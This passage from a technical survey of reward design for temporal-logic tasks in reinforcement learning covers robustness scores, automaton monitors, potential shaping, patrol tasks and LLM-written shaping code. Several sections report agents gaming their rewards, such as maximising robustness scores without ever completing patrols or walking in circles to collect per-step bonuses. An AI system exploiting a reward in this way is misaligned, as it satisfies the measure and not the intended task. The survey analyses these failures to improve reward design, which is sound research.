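Training with each reward took 80 updates, each using 10 runs of about six seconds. During training, the researchers removed the toaster and let the hand pass through the space where it would have stood, with a penalty that grew the deeper the hand went. They left the table in place and restarted the run if the robot hit it.

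They then ran each trained policy ten times. The policy trained on the robustness score placed the toast every time. The one trained on the handwritten reward failed to learn the task because it never learned when to open the gripper.

Ten successes in ten trials is strong but limited evidence, since a policy with a true success rate of 74% would achieve this about one time in twenty. The experiment also compares the score with only one handwritten reward. The first two terms of that reward conflict because the slot is at the toaster. The researchers say that an exhaustive search for better weights was infeasible on a physical robot.

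Li and colleagues made a wider comparison in two simulated tasks, in which an arm with three joints moved around obstacles. When the arm had to reach a single goal, a well-tuned reward based on distances did about as well as the robustness score. When it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, the robustness score did considerably better, and a sparse reward for visiting them in the right order produced no useful policy. However, they compared the policies by their robustness scores, which favours the policy trained to maximise that score.

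They also warn about scale. The score depends only on the worst part of the formula, which concentrates training on whatever is holding the robot back. But the gripper's position runs from 0 to 100, while the hand is a fraction of a metre from the slot. If the gripper is 40 units off and the hand is 0.3 metres away, the score is −40, and moving the hand does not change it. The robot may then work only on the gripper. Li and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the gripper's score by hand. Rescaling a part never changes whether a run satisfies the formula, but it changes which failed runs rank higher. A designer who uses robustness scores therefore still has to choose weights, although they do not appear in the formula.

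### Half the task can earn nothing

Even when every part has the same scale, using the smallest score can hide progress on the other parts. Suppose a robot starts at position 5 in a corridor that runs from 0 to 10. It should visit A, at position 0, and B, at position 10, in either order. The formula is "eventually within 1 of A, and eventually within 1 of B".

At the start, the robot is 5 away from each point, so both parts score 1 − 5 = −4. The table shows how the robot's actions change the score.

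| Run | A's part | B's part | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Goes to A and returns to 5 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Goes to 4, then to 6 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Goes to A, then to 8 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Goes to A, then to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that visits A and comes back has done half the task but earns no more than one that never moved. A robot that takes one step towards each point but reaches neither scores higher than both. A robot that has learned to reach A gets no extra reward for it until it also goes past its starting point towards B.

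Adding the two parts would give credit for A, but the sign of the total would no longer show whether the run satisfies the formula. If the robot visited A and then turned back at 8.5, the sum would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive although the robot never visited B. Taking the minimum prevents this, and it also prevents the robot from making up for missing B by doing especially well at A. On the flag task, by contrast, the robot could earn more by collecting one flag early than by collecting both.

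### A high average can hide failures

A second problem appears when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from a wall, so that its score is its smallest distance from the wall minus 1. One policy crosses open ground where it usually stays 11 metres away, but half the time it slips and ends up against the wall. Its score is +10 or −1 with equal chance, an average of

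0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5

Another policy always stays at least 2 metres away and scores +1 every time. Training on the average score favours the first policy, which satisfies the formula only half the time, over the second, which always satisfies it.

Capping the score at +1 fixes this example, because the first policy then averages 0, but it does not fix every case. A policy that scores +1 or −0.1 with equal chance averages 0.45 and still beats one that always scores +0.4. The average matches the chance of satisfaction in every case only with a completion reward, which gives all satisfying runs the same score and all failing runs the same lower score.

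A positive score therefore means that a run satisfies the formula, but the policy with the highest average score need not have the highest chance of satisfying it. When nothing is random and the task is possible, the highest-scoring policy does satisfy the formula, because the best run has a positive score. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues call the lack of a general guarantee a key limitation of robustness rewards. On some patrol tasks, these rewards have risen even though the agent never completed the task.

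### A monitor that records the stage

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) combines robustness scores with an automaton. In the paper's tool, SPECTRL, a user can write "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)" for a drone that should fly to q and then to p without hitting a building O or running out of fuel. The tool turns this into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store numbers.

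For the drone, the monitor has four registers. The first stores 1 minus the drone's distance from q when the monitor counts q as reached, and the second does the same for p. The other two store the drone's smallest distance from the building and its lowest fuel level so far. The drone's reward at the end is the smallest of the four values.

The agent has extra actions that let it choose when to count a point as reached. If it counts q as reached when it first comes within 0.9, it stores 0.1, but if it waits until it is within 0.2, it stores 0.8. The policy also receives the monitor's state, which, unlike a robustness score alone, shows whether to head for q or p.

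Before shaping, a run that never reaches a final state of the monitor earns a reward of −∞, as *DistSPECTRL* (2022) explains for a multi-agent version. SPECTRL instead gives such a run partial credit for completing more subtasks and for getting closer to completing the current one. The shaped reward uses bounds on the possible values so that an unfinished run can earn less than every finished one.

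Because of this ordering, Jothimurugan and colleagues can guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy in a deterministic environment. If any run can finish, the best run is a finished one, and shaping does not change its reward. They give no such guarantee when outcomes depend on chance. A policy that always gets part of the way can then earn a higher average reward than a policy that sometimes finishes and otherwise gets stuck early, as on the flag task.

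The unshaped reward would not help here, because any policy with some chance of not finishing has an average reward of −∞. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that shaping also works well in practice in environments with randomness. SPECTRL's policies succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task in their benchmark, and SPECTRL substantially outperformed the robustness rewards of Li and colleagues.

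### Potentials from distance

Distances can also be put in a potential, so that the added rewards cancel. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) does this with a symbolic automaton, whose edges carry conditions on numbers, such as x ≥ 4, instead of simple labels. Unlike a potential that counts edges, this one changes as the agent moves within a stage.

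The potential Φ estimates how far the agent still has to travel, ignoring walls. It is the smallest total distance over the routes that make progress in the automaton, where each total is the distance to the region that triggers the next edge plus the distances between the later regions. At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the decrease in Φ, plus a completion reward when it finishes.

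In the corridor, the robot starts 4 away from the region around A, and the regions around A and B are 9 apart by the paper's measure, so the potential starts at 13. If the robot visits A and returns to position 5, it is 4 away from the region around B. The potential has then fallen to 4, and the robot has earned a reward of 9. Under the robustness score, the same run earned no reward.

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that this shaping preserves the policy with the highest probability of completion. They do not discount rewards, so the completion reward alone ranks policies correctly. Their theorem relies on the result of Ng and colleagues, which requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode can end. Their potential is 0 when the robot completes the task, but its definition does not make it 0 when time runs out.

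This can change which policy is best. Suppose the completion reward is 10, the length of the corridor, since the 2023 version of the paper recommends using the largest distance between two states. One policy never completes the task. It always visits A and is back at 5 when time runs out, for a return of 9. A second policy completes the task 30% of the time, for a return of 13 + 10 = 23, and otherwise ends at the start, for a return of 0. Its average return is 6.9, so it ranks below the first policy. If the potential were 0 at every ending, the first policy would average 13 and the second 16, so the second would correctly rank higher.

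The experiments used Q-learning on four gridworld tasks where the agent slipped sideways in 10% of its moves. On a 25 × 25 grid with three regions to visit in order, the agent learned nothing useful from either a completion reward or an edge-count potential in 50,000 rounds of training, but it found successful runs relatively quickly with the distance potential. The agent also learned fastest with the distance potential on a 6 × 6 grid with one region to reach.

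The completion reward performed well on a task with two possible routes, A then B then D, or C then D. The second route has fewer edges in the automaton but was much longer on the map because of the walls. The edge-count potential led agents towards C, and they seldom completed the task. The distance potential did far better than the edge-count potential. The completion reward doesn't favour either route until the agent has completed one, so the automaton's edge counts can't steer the agent towards the longer route.

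### Putting safety before comfort

In many tasks, some requirements also matter more than others. *HPRS* (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping; Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) divides requirements into safety, target and comfort. For example, a car on a track must not hit the walls (safety) and must complete a lap (target). It should also meet five comfort requirements, which cover its speed, steering and distance from the centre of the track.

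Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1. The safety score can only be 0 or 1, and the others can take any value in between. The potential is the sum of the scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of all the more important requirements. Halfway round the track, a car that is safe and fully comfortable has a potential of

1 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4

The potential is 7 at the end of the lap and 0 if the car hits a wall. Comfort counts for little early in the lap because it is multiplied by the target's score. Berducci and colleagues designed the reward this way partly because the worst requirement masks the others in a robustness score for one long formula.

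The reward is the rise in potential at each step, plus a base reward of 1 for completing the lap. Berducci and colleagues prove that, for γ = 1, adding the rise in potential doesn't change which policy is best under the base reward. But the base reward does not include comfort, so if the theorem held exactly during training, comfort could only decide between policies that were equally likely to complete the lap.

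The method nevertheless improved comfort in their experiments, and two gaps between the proof and the training may help explain why. One is that they used γ = 0.99 on four of their tasks, while the reward formula omits γ. If the program applies the formula as printed, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent receives about 1% of the potential of every state it passes through, discounted in the usual way, so it earns more by staying comfortable throughout.

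The other gap concerns the potential at the end of an episode. With γ = 1, a car that completes a comfortable lap earns 1 + 7 − 1 = 7, which is the base reward plus its final potential minus its starting potential. A car that hits a wall earns −1. A car that drives comfortably but runs out of time after 90% of the lap ends with a potential of 6.4 and earns 5.4. A policy that always does this therefore scores higher than one that completes the lap 75% of the time and crashes otherwise, which averages 5.0. Some designers would want this ranking because safety comes first, but it reverses the ranking under the base reward, where the policy that never finishes averages 0 and the other averages 0.75.

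Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including driving and walking, and on small real racing cars. They report faster training and better results than earlier methods. They give each run 1 for safety, 0.5 for reaching the target and up to 0.25 for comfort, so only a run that is both safe and successful can score 1.5 or more. An average of 1.5 does not prove that every run succeeded, because half the runs could score 1.75 and the rest 1.25 for being safe and comfortable without reaching the target. They accept that the sparse base reward can be enough for simple tasks where the agent easily reaches the target, but they call it completely ineffective for more complex ones.

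### Paying the score at every step

Quantitative reward monitors give the agent the formula's current value as a reward at every step, without using a potential. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025; AAAI 2026) uses a version of temporal logic in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. As in SPECTRL, registers store the largest and smallest values so far. The designer gives each formula a weight, and the agent receives the weighted sum of the formulas' values. If it breaks a safety requirement, it receives a fixed reward of 0 or less for the rest of the run.

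Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor computes the formula's value correctly, but the policy with the highest return may still not complete the task. Their specification for Acrobot shows why. Acrobot is a simulated pendulum with two links, and the agent has to swing its tip up to a height of 1, which ends the episode. The monitor gives a reward of 50 times the value of "eventually reach the goal" (the greatest height so far) and subtracts 1 per step. This example omits a smaller reward for speed.

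An agent whose tip has reached 0.9 earns 45 − 1 = 44 on every later step, even if the tip falls back. Reaching the goal earns 50 − 1 = 49 once and ends the episode. With two or more steps left and little discounting, the agent earns more by not finishing. Under the Boolean monitor, which treats the goal as either reached or not, the agent earns −1 per step until it succeeds and 9 when it does, so it does best by finishing quickly.

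Another gap in the formal definition is that the agent's state includes the monitor's state but not its registers, although the reward depends on them. Two runs can therefore be in the same state and receive different rewards for the same move. The product of environment and automaton was meant to prevent this.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared the two monitors against handwritten rewards in 12 environments. The table shows some of their results for task completion, averaged over all of training.

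| Environment | Handwritten reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.33% | 84.38% | 84.95% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |

Although its reward can favour not finishing the task, the quantitative monitor did far better than the Boolean one on Acrobot. However, the percentages are averages of a score between 0 and 1 that each run receives at its last step, and a run can get part of that score without completing the task. In Cartpole, where a cart has to carry an upright pole to a goal, half the score is for the cart's position and half for the pole's balance, so a cart that reaches the goal with its pole fallen over counts as 50% complete. The Acrobot percentage therefore doesn't show how many runs reached the target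 height.

The quantitative monitor outperformed the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, in several by less than two percentage points. The Boolean monitor was ahead by about three points on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice. Adalat and Belardinelli, who say that the quantitative monitor consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean one, explain that in small grids a measure of distance ignores obstacles and can draw the agent into unproductive areas. The handwritten rewards had the highest figure in nine of the 12 environments, though some used information that the monitors did not have.

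## Patrol tasks that never end

Most of the tasks so far are over once the agent has completed them, but a patrol has no last step. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, use the example of an agent that should keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region and never enter a blue one. With r, g, y and b for being in each region, the formula is:

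always (eventually r ∧ eventually g ∧ eventually y) ∧ always ¬b

"Always eventually r" means that at every step the agent must still have another visit to red ahead of it, so it has to visit red infinitely often. The agent violates the formula as soon as it enters blue, but it can't satisfy the formula by completing any finite number of laps, because it might stop after the next one. A program therefore has no step at which it could give a completion reward.

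### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton has states and moves like the automata in earlier sections, but it accepts a run only if the run passes an accepting state infinitely often. For the patrol it needs five states:

- state 1, where red comes next;
- state 2, where green comes next;
- state 3, where yellow comes next;
- state 0, the accepting state, which follows yellow and leads back to looking for red;
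- the trap, which follows any visit to blue.

The formula does not fix an order. An agent that circles in the order red, yellow, green also visits the accepting state infinitely often, but only once every two laps, because the automaton doesn't count yellow until it has read green.

Some tasks, such as "eventually always a", need an automaton that involves a guess, because no finite run shows that the final unbroken stretch of a has begun. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton gives the agent an extra action for declaring that the stretch has started. If a fails after that, the automaton cannot go back. Omega-regular properties are those that Büchi automata can express, and every LTL formula expresses one.

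### Why counting visits can mislead

Sadigh and colleagues published an early method in 2014 that used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets, each with a set of good moves and a set of bad moves. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the good moves happen infinitely often and the bad ones only finitely often. The method took one pair at a time, rewarding its good moves and penalising its bad ones. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid of four cells where this method fails.

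The agent starts in one corner. It must settle for ever in either of the two neighbouring cells, and never enter the cell diagonally opposite. At each step it can rest or move to one of the two cells next to it at random, here with equal chances. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two cells, so an agent that lands in the other one moves on. Half the time that takes it back to the start for another try, and half the time into the forbidden cell. Its chance P of settling in the rewarded cell is therefore

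P = ½ + ½ × ½ × P, which gives P = 2/3.

Neither pair leads to the policy that always succeeds.

A Büchi automaton marks only good moves, so there is no pair to choose, but a reward of 1 for each accepting move can still favor the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first is certain to make an accepting move every ten steps, so it always satisfies the task and averages a reward of 0.1 per step. The second has a 50% chance of making an accepting move at every step and otherwise never makes one, so it averages 0.5 per step but satisfies the task only half the time.

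*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) moved the problem to the office gridworld, where a robot patrols four corner rooms, A to D. An electrical wire hangs across the path between A and B. The robot can reach B through D and C and return the same way, or it can try to fix the wire. Trying to fix it permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5, but otherwise opens a shorter patrol route.

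If every leg between neighbouring rooms takes equally long and the repair takes no time, the safe round has six legs and the short round has four. With a reward of 1 per round, the safe policy earns 1/6 ≈ 0.17 per leg, and the risky policy earns 0.8/4 = 0.2 on average. The robot therefore earns more by risking the repair, although this lowers its chance of patrolling forever from 100% to 80%.

### Discounting by visits instead of time

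The problem disappears if visits that come sooner or more often are worth no more in total. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, achieve this by discounting only when the agent makes an accepting step. The first such step pays 1, the next pays ζ, the one after that ζ², and so on, where ζ (zeta) is a number between 0 and 1. A run with infinitely many accepting steps earns

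1 + ζ + ζ² + … = 1 / (1 − ζ)

however far apart they are. With ζ = 0.9, the safe office robot earns 10 and the risky one 8.

A learning algorithm multiplies the value of the next state by ζ after an accepting step and leaves it unchanged after any other step, so it doesn't need to count the steps.

This reward can still rank policies wrongly if ζ is too low. Suppose policy A satisfies the task in 20% of runs and otherwise earns nothing, while policy B always makes three accepting steps and then fails forever.

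| | ζ = 0.9 | ζ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Policy B | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 |

With ζ = 0.9, the best policy never satisfies the task. As ζ approaches 1, A's return grows without limit, but B's never exceeds 3, the number of accepting steps it makes.

In general, a policy that satisfies the task with probability p earns at least p/(1 − ζ), and one that makes n accepting steps and then fails earns (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ). The first is certain to rank higher if

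p > 1 − ζⁿ, or equivalently ζ > (1 − p)^(1/n).

For A and B, ζ has to be above 0.928. If B made 100 accepting steps before failing, ζ would have to be above 0.9977.

In the 2018 version of the method, each accepting step sends the run to an added target state with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent aims to reach that state. A run avoids the target through n accepting steps with probability ζⁿ, so 1 − ζⁿ is the probability of reaching it within those steps. (The 2020 paper gives (1 − ζ)ⁿ in place of ζⁿ, but ζⁿ follows from its construction.) With ζ = 0.9, B reaches the target with probability 0.271 and A with probability 0.2, the same ranking as before.

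In the 2018 version, the reward for reaching the target comes late, after 100 accepting steps on average if ζ = 0.99. The 2020 scheme instead gives a reward at each accepting step, equal to the probability that the run would have got that far. The agent therefore gets its first reward much sooner, and the ranking of policies stays the same because the expected total is the chance of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ.

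Hahn and colleagues also prove that a high enough ζ always exists in a finite environment. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) × f < δ

where δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best, and f is the largest average number of accepting steps that any policy makes before its run settles into its final pattern. For A and B, δ = 0.2 and f = 3, so any ζ above 0.933 is enough. A designer seldom knows either number.

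If some policy satisfies the task with certainty, it has the highest value for every ζ, because only such a policy receives the full 1/(1 − ζ). But the margin can be too small to learn. In one test, the agent chose between two chains of states. The first had accepting steps throughout but ended where no more were possible, while the second had none until it reached a loop where they recur forever. With 20 accepting steps in the first chain and ζ = 0.5, its value would be 0.999999 of the second's. At low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting mixture of the two succeeded half the time. At higher values, the agent always chose the second chain.

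Without a time discount, the agent has no reason to make accepting steps sooner rather than later. Suppose that in some state, one action makes an accepting step and another does nothing, and both lead back to the same state. Waiting keeps the full 1/(1 − ζ) available, and the accepting step earns 1 + ζ/(1 − ζ), which is the same amount. But an agent that always waits would never satisfy the task. Hahn and colleagues' program therefore picks at random among equally rated actions, so that the agent eventually makes accepting steps.

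### Eventual discounting and a side reward

In 2023, Voloshin, Verma and Yue used nearly the same reward under the name eventual discounting. As Shah and colleagues define it, each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of γ raised to the number of visits so far, including the current one. The reward for the first visit is therefore γ instead of 1, which multiplies every return by γ without changing their ranking.

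Shah and colleagues want the agent to satisfy a formula and also to collect an ordinary reward along the way. In their two-dimensional environment, FlatWorld, small purple regions pay a bonus. The agent should collect as much of this side reward as it can, but only by policies that are as likely as possible to satisfy the formula. They train it on

side reward + λ × reward for accepting visits

and prove that a large enough weight λ gives the right priority, provided there is a clear gap between the best policies for the formula and all others. The size of that gap is usually unknown, so in practice they tune λ by trial.

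Changing the weight on the patrol reward does not help an agent that has never reached the accepting state. In FlatWorld, the agent earns nothing for the patrol until it has found all three regions and stayed out of blue, but it can find purple regions from the start. Without shaping, agents tended to settle near a cluster of purple regions and ignore the patrol.

### CyclER: rewards for part of a lap

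CyclER, short for Cycle Experience Replay, adds progress rewards to eventual discounting. Before training, a program searches the automaton for every path from the start to an accepting state, and every path from one accepting state to the next, leaving out paths with unnecessary loops. After each training run, it works out the rewards as follows:

1. It cuts the run at each visit to an accepting state.
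2. For each piece, it goes through all the paths that could apply. A path with k moves pays 1/k for each of its moves that the agent made, but only the first time in that piece.
3. It chooses the path with the highest total and gives its payments to the steps that earned them.

In the paper's example, a run passes through automaton states 1, 2, 2 and 3 as the agent visits red and then green. Three paths lead from the start to acceptance.

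| Path | Payments on this run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and yellow all at once | None | 0 |
| Red, then green and yellow at once | 1/2 for red | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 for red, 1/3 for green | 2/3 |

CyclER uses the last path, so the run gets a reward of 2/3, whereas eventual discounting alone would give 0. The other two paths are impossible on this map because the regions don't overlap. A potential that counts edges has trouble with such shortcuts, as the coffee task showed. CyclER can avoid them without a map because a path the agent cannot follow rarely has the highest total.

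The reward for visiting red depends on what the agent does later, because that affects which path is chosen. If the run had ended after red, the middle path would have been chosen and the reward for red would have been 1/2. Going on to green raises the total by only 1/6, and reaching yellow raises it by another 1/3. The program therefore has to wait until the end of a piece before it can assign any rewards.

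Rewarding each move only once prevents the fault that made the simulated cyclist ride in circles. Shah and colleagues describe an automaton whose accepting path runs from state 3 through 1 and 2 and back to 3, but the agent can also loop through 1, 2 and 0. Both routes include the move from 1 to 2. If that move were rewarded every time, the agent could repeat the second loop for ever and collect unlimited reward without reaching state 3. The policy receives a record of the moves already rewarded, so the agent can tell when another loop would bring no reward.

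The rewards for a full lap add up to 1, the same as for an accepting visit. Shah and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return still has close to the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. An agent can still earn something for an unfinished lap, but only once. For example, a policy that always visits red and green and then stops has a return of 2/3. A policy that patrols forever with probability p has a return of about p/(1 − γ), or 50p if γ = 0.98, which is higher whenever p is above 1.3%.

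However, this comparison assumes endless runs, and the training runs in FlatWorld lasted 120 steps. If a run is long enough for only two laps, the patrolling policy has to succeed about a third of the time to rank higher. The incentive to stop partway is then much closer to the incentive on the flag task.

### Two rewards that rose while the patrol failed

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot environments. In Zones, the robot had to keep visiting four coloured zones, with a small penalty for entering hazard areas. In Buttons, it had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles called gremlins, and could collect bonuses on the way.

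They compared CyclER with LCER, which combines eventual discounting with counterfactual experience, and also trained LCER without the side reward. In the two robot environments, they also compared CyclER with two rewards based on robustness scores: the score that Li and colleagues used for the toast task, and BHNR, which scores a window of the run instead of the whole run.

They trained each method with five random seeds, then ran the best policies for longer than in training and averaged the results over 50 runs. Each cell below gives accepting visits per run, followed by the side reward.

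| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| LCER without side reward | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| Robustness score | not tested | 0.0 / −4.0 | 0.0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 35.8 |

Only CyclER reached the accepting state in all three environments. LCER collected more side reward in each but never completed a lap. CyclER's side reward was low in Zones, probably because a robot that crosses the area repeatedly meets more hazards than one that stays put.

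The agents trained on the two robustness rewards learned to increase those rewards but never reached an accepting state. They exploited the rewards, and the definition of the score explains how. In a finite run, each step has a value, which is the agent's best score for red from that step on. The score of "always eventually red" is the smallest of these values. The smallest is the value for the last step, which depends only on the agent's final position. The score therefore measures how close the agent is to red when the run ends, and earlier visits to red don't affect it.

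In Zones, a condition's score is minus the distance to its zone, so the whole formula's score is minus the distance from the robot's last position to the farthest of the four zones. The best policy therefore ends the run where the farthest zone is as close as possible, whether or not the robot has visited any of the zones.

In Buttons, a robot gets the highest score by finishing midway between the two buttons. Touching a gremlin doesn't lower the score, which is the minimum of a gremlin part and a button part. The button part always sets that minimum because it is never above 0, while the gremlin part is a distance and so can't be negative. BHNR uses a window, but the windows that worked best, 700 steps in Zones and 750 in Buttons, were as long as the training runs, so they did not avoid the problem.

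CyclER also used distances in these two environments, but differently. It scores only the condition for the next move of a path, such as "in the green zone", and rewards the change in that score from one step to the next. The condition has no "always" or "eventually" in it, so its score depends on a single position. Going back and forth earns nothing overall if moving away loses as much reward as moving closer gains, as in the paper's formula. However, one passage describes rewarding only positive changes, which would bring back the cyclist's incentive. The proof about the best policy covers the version that gives one reward per move, not this one.

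A side reward can also outweigh a progress reward if the progress reward's weight, λ, is too low. In FlatWorld, CyclER still ignored the patrol with λ at 100 or 200, but made about two accepting visits per run with λ at 300 or 400. On a simpler patrol with only red and yellow and no side reward, LCER also learned the task, though more slowly than CyclER and with fewer laps. For a formula such as "eventually always a", with no distance to measure, CyclER has no intermediate moves to reward and gives the same signal as LCER.

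Even two or three accepting visits don't prove that an agent would patrol forever. One agent trained with LCER alone completed a lap in FlatWorld and then turned back without making obvious progress towards another.

### Average reward

Tasks without an end can also suit average reward per step, measured over an endless run. This measure weights early and late rewards equally, so the designer does not have to choose a discount factor. Potential-based shaping still works, with γ dropped from the shaping reward. If the potential depends only on the state, the added rewards over n steps sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). With potentials between 0 and 10, they change the average over 1,000 steps by at most 0.01 and do not change the average over an endless run.

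Jiang and colleagues, who advised a cleaning robot to keep a person in view, compute the potential from the formula. Their program finds every combination of state and action from which the robot can be certain of never breaking the advice. These combinations form the safe set, and all get the same high potential. The others get a lower potential, which in this example decreases with distance from the safe set. A cell where the robot can see the person now but might lose sight of them at the next step is outside the set. When the advice was accurate, shaping did no better than blocking the actions that went against it.

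Shaping of this kind preserves the policy with the highest average, but that policy may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, as in the office robot example. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by restricting the problem in two ways. Every state of the environment must be reachable from every other, which rules out robots that break for good. The task must also be an absolute liveness property, meaning that no finite beginning can spoil it. "Keep visiting red, green and yellow" qualifies, but "never enter blue" does not, because one visit to blue violates it permanently. The nearest task the method can handle is "from some point on, never enter blue".

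Under these conditions, either the best policy satisfies the task with probability 1 or no policy can satisfy it at all. A reward of 1 for each accepting move may still favour frequent visits over rare ones, but it can no longer favour a policy that risks failing the task.

The automaton can still get stuck after a wrong guess, and a single endless run has no new episode to reset it. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its start, for a penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent can keep collecting rewards without ever satisfying the task. Suppose a robot can satisfy its task either by eventually staying at A forever or by returning to B again and again, but it is always forced out of A after nine steps, and each trip to B takes 20. The robot could guess that it will stay at A, collect nine rewards, reset the automaton and repeat.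 With a penalty of 1, this earns (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 per step, compared with 1/20 = 0.05 for visiting B. With a penalty of 10, it earns −0.1 per step.

If the automaton reaches a state from which it can never accept, the program resets it automatically and applies the same penalty. Kazemi and colleagues call this reward shaping, because it saves the agent time without changing which policy is best.

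The researchers compared their method with the 2019 version of the ζ method and a similar discounted method, training each in one continuous run of 10 million steps. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each test case. In every case, some combinations led the new method to a policy with a success probability of 1, while in many cases none did for the other two. Those two methods were designed for training in episodes, and they also found the best policies once the researchers allowed restarts. Training times were then mixed. The new method took 1.0 second on one small grid, compared with 20.2 for the ζ method, but 16.4 seconds on the largest grid, compared with 3.5.

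Kazemi and colleagues also add a side reward, and maximizing it while satisfying the formula can require unlimited memory in a patrol task, unlike in a finite one. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it stays in one state but has to visit another state infinitely often. If it stays for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2) per step, or 0.98 for k = 98. By increasing k after every visit, it can bring the average up to 1 and still satisfy the formula, but keeping track of k then takes unlimited memory.

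The reward machine uses a fixed amount of memory to get close to the maximum side reward while still satisfying the formula. Most of the time, the agent collects the side reward. At each step, the machine has a small probability of switching to a second mode, in which every step carries a penalty until the agent makes an accepting move. Making the switches rarer can bring the side reward closer to its maximum. In seven test cases, the largest with 28 states, the agents satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned nearly the highest possible side reward.

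## Key-and-door tasks with shaping written by a language model

In the cases so far, people chose the rewards or wrote the program that computed them, but a language model can also do this from an English description of the task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this in MiniGrid, a public set of small grid worlds, and examined how the model's rewards went wrong.

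### The task and the five conditions

In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. As a formula, this is "eventually (key and eventually (door open and eventually goal))". The environment gives a reward only at the goal. In KeyCorridor, the agent must first search several rooms off a corridor to find the key.

The model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a Python function that computes the reward after every step. The function receives the environment's own reward and facts such as what the agent is carrying. It also has a small memory that lasts for one episode, where it can record that the agent has already picked up the key. This memory serves the same purpose as the automaton's state, but the paper describes the agent's input as only a view of 7 × 7 cells, so the agent can't see which bonuses it has already received.

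The researchers compared five conditions:

- no shaping, with only the reward at the goal;
- one-shot code, which the model writes in a single attempt;
- revised code, which the model can rewrite up to three times, each time after a trial run of 500 episodes;
- handwritten shaping, with bonuses that people had tuned;
- random network distillation (RND), a bonus for unfamiliar observations that uses no knowledge of the task.

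They trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes, using ten random seeds per condition. The language model wrote new code for each seed. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Handwritten | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
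| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

The one-shot average of 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8 is not typical of individual runs, because the standard deviation was 47.3 points. That is about the spread that would result if six of the ten programs worked almost perfectly and four failed. To find the cause of the variation, the researchers trained agents with every combination of five programs and five training seeds. They estimate that the choice of program explained 96% of the variation, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

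Shaping hurt performance on LavaGap, where the agent has to reach the goal without touching lava, and on FourRooms, where it has to navigate several rooms. On LavaGap, the one-shot code lowered success by 26 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Extra rewards help less when the agent already reaches the goal in many episodes, and they can still mislead it. Revising the code recovered only part of the loss.

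### Reward flooding

Wang and colleagues use the term reward flooding for per-step bonuses that outweigh the reward for the task. One program for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

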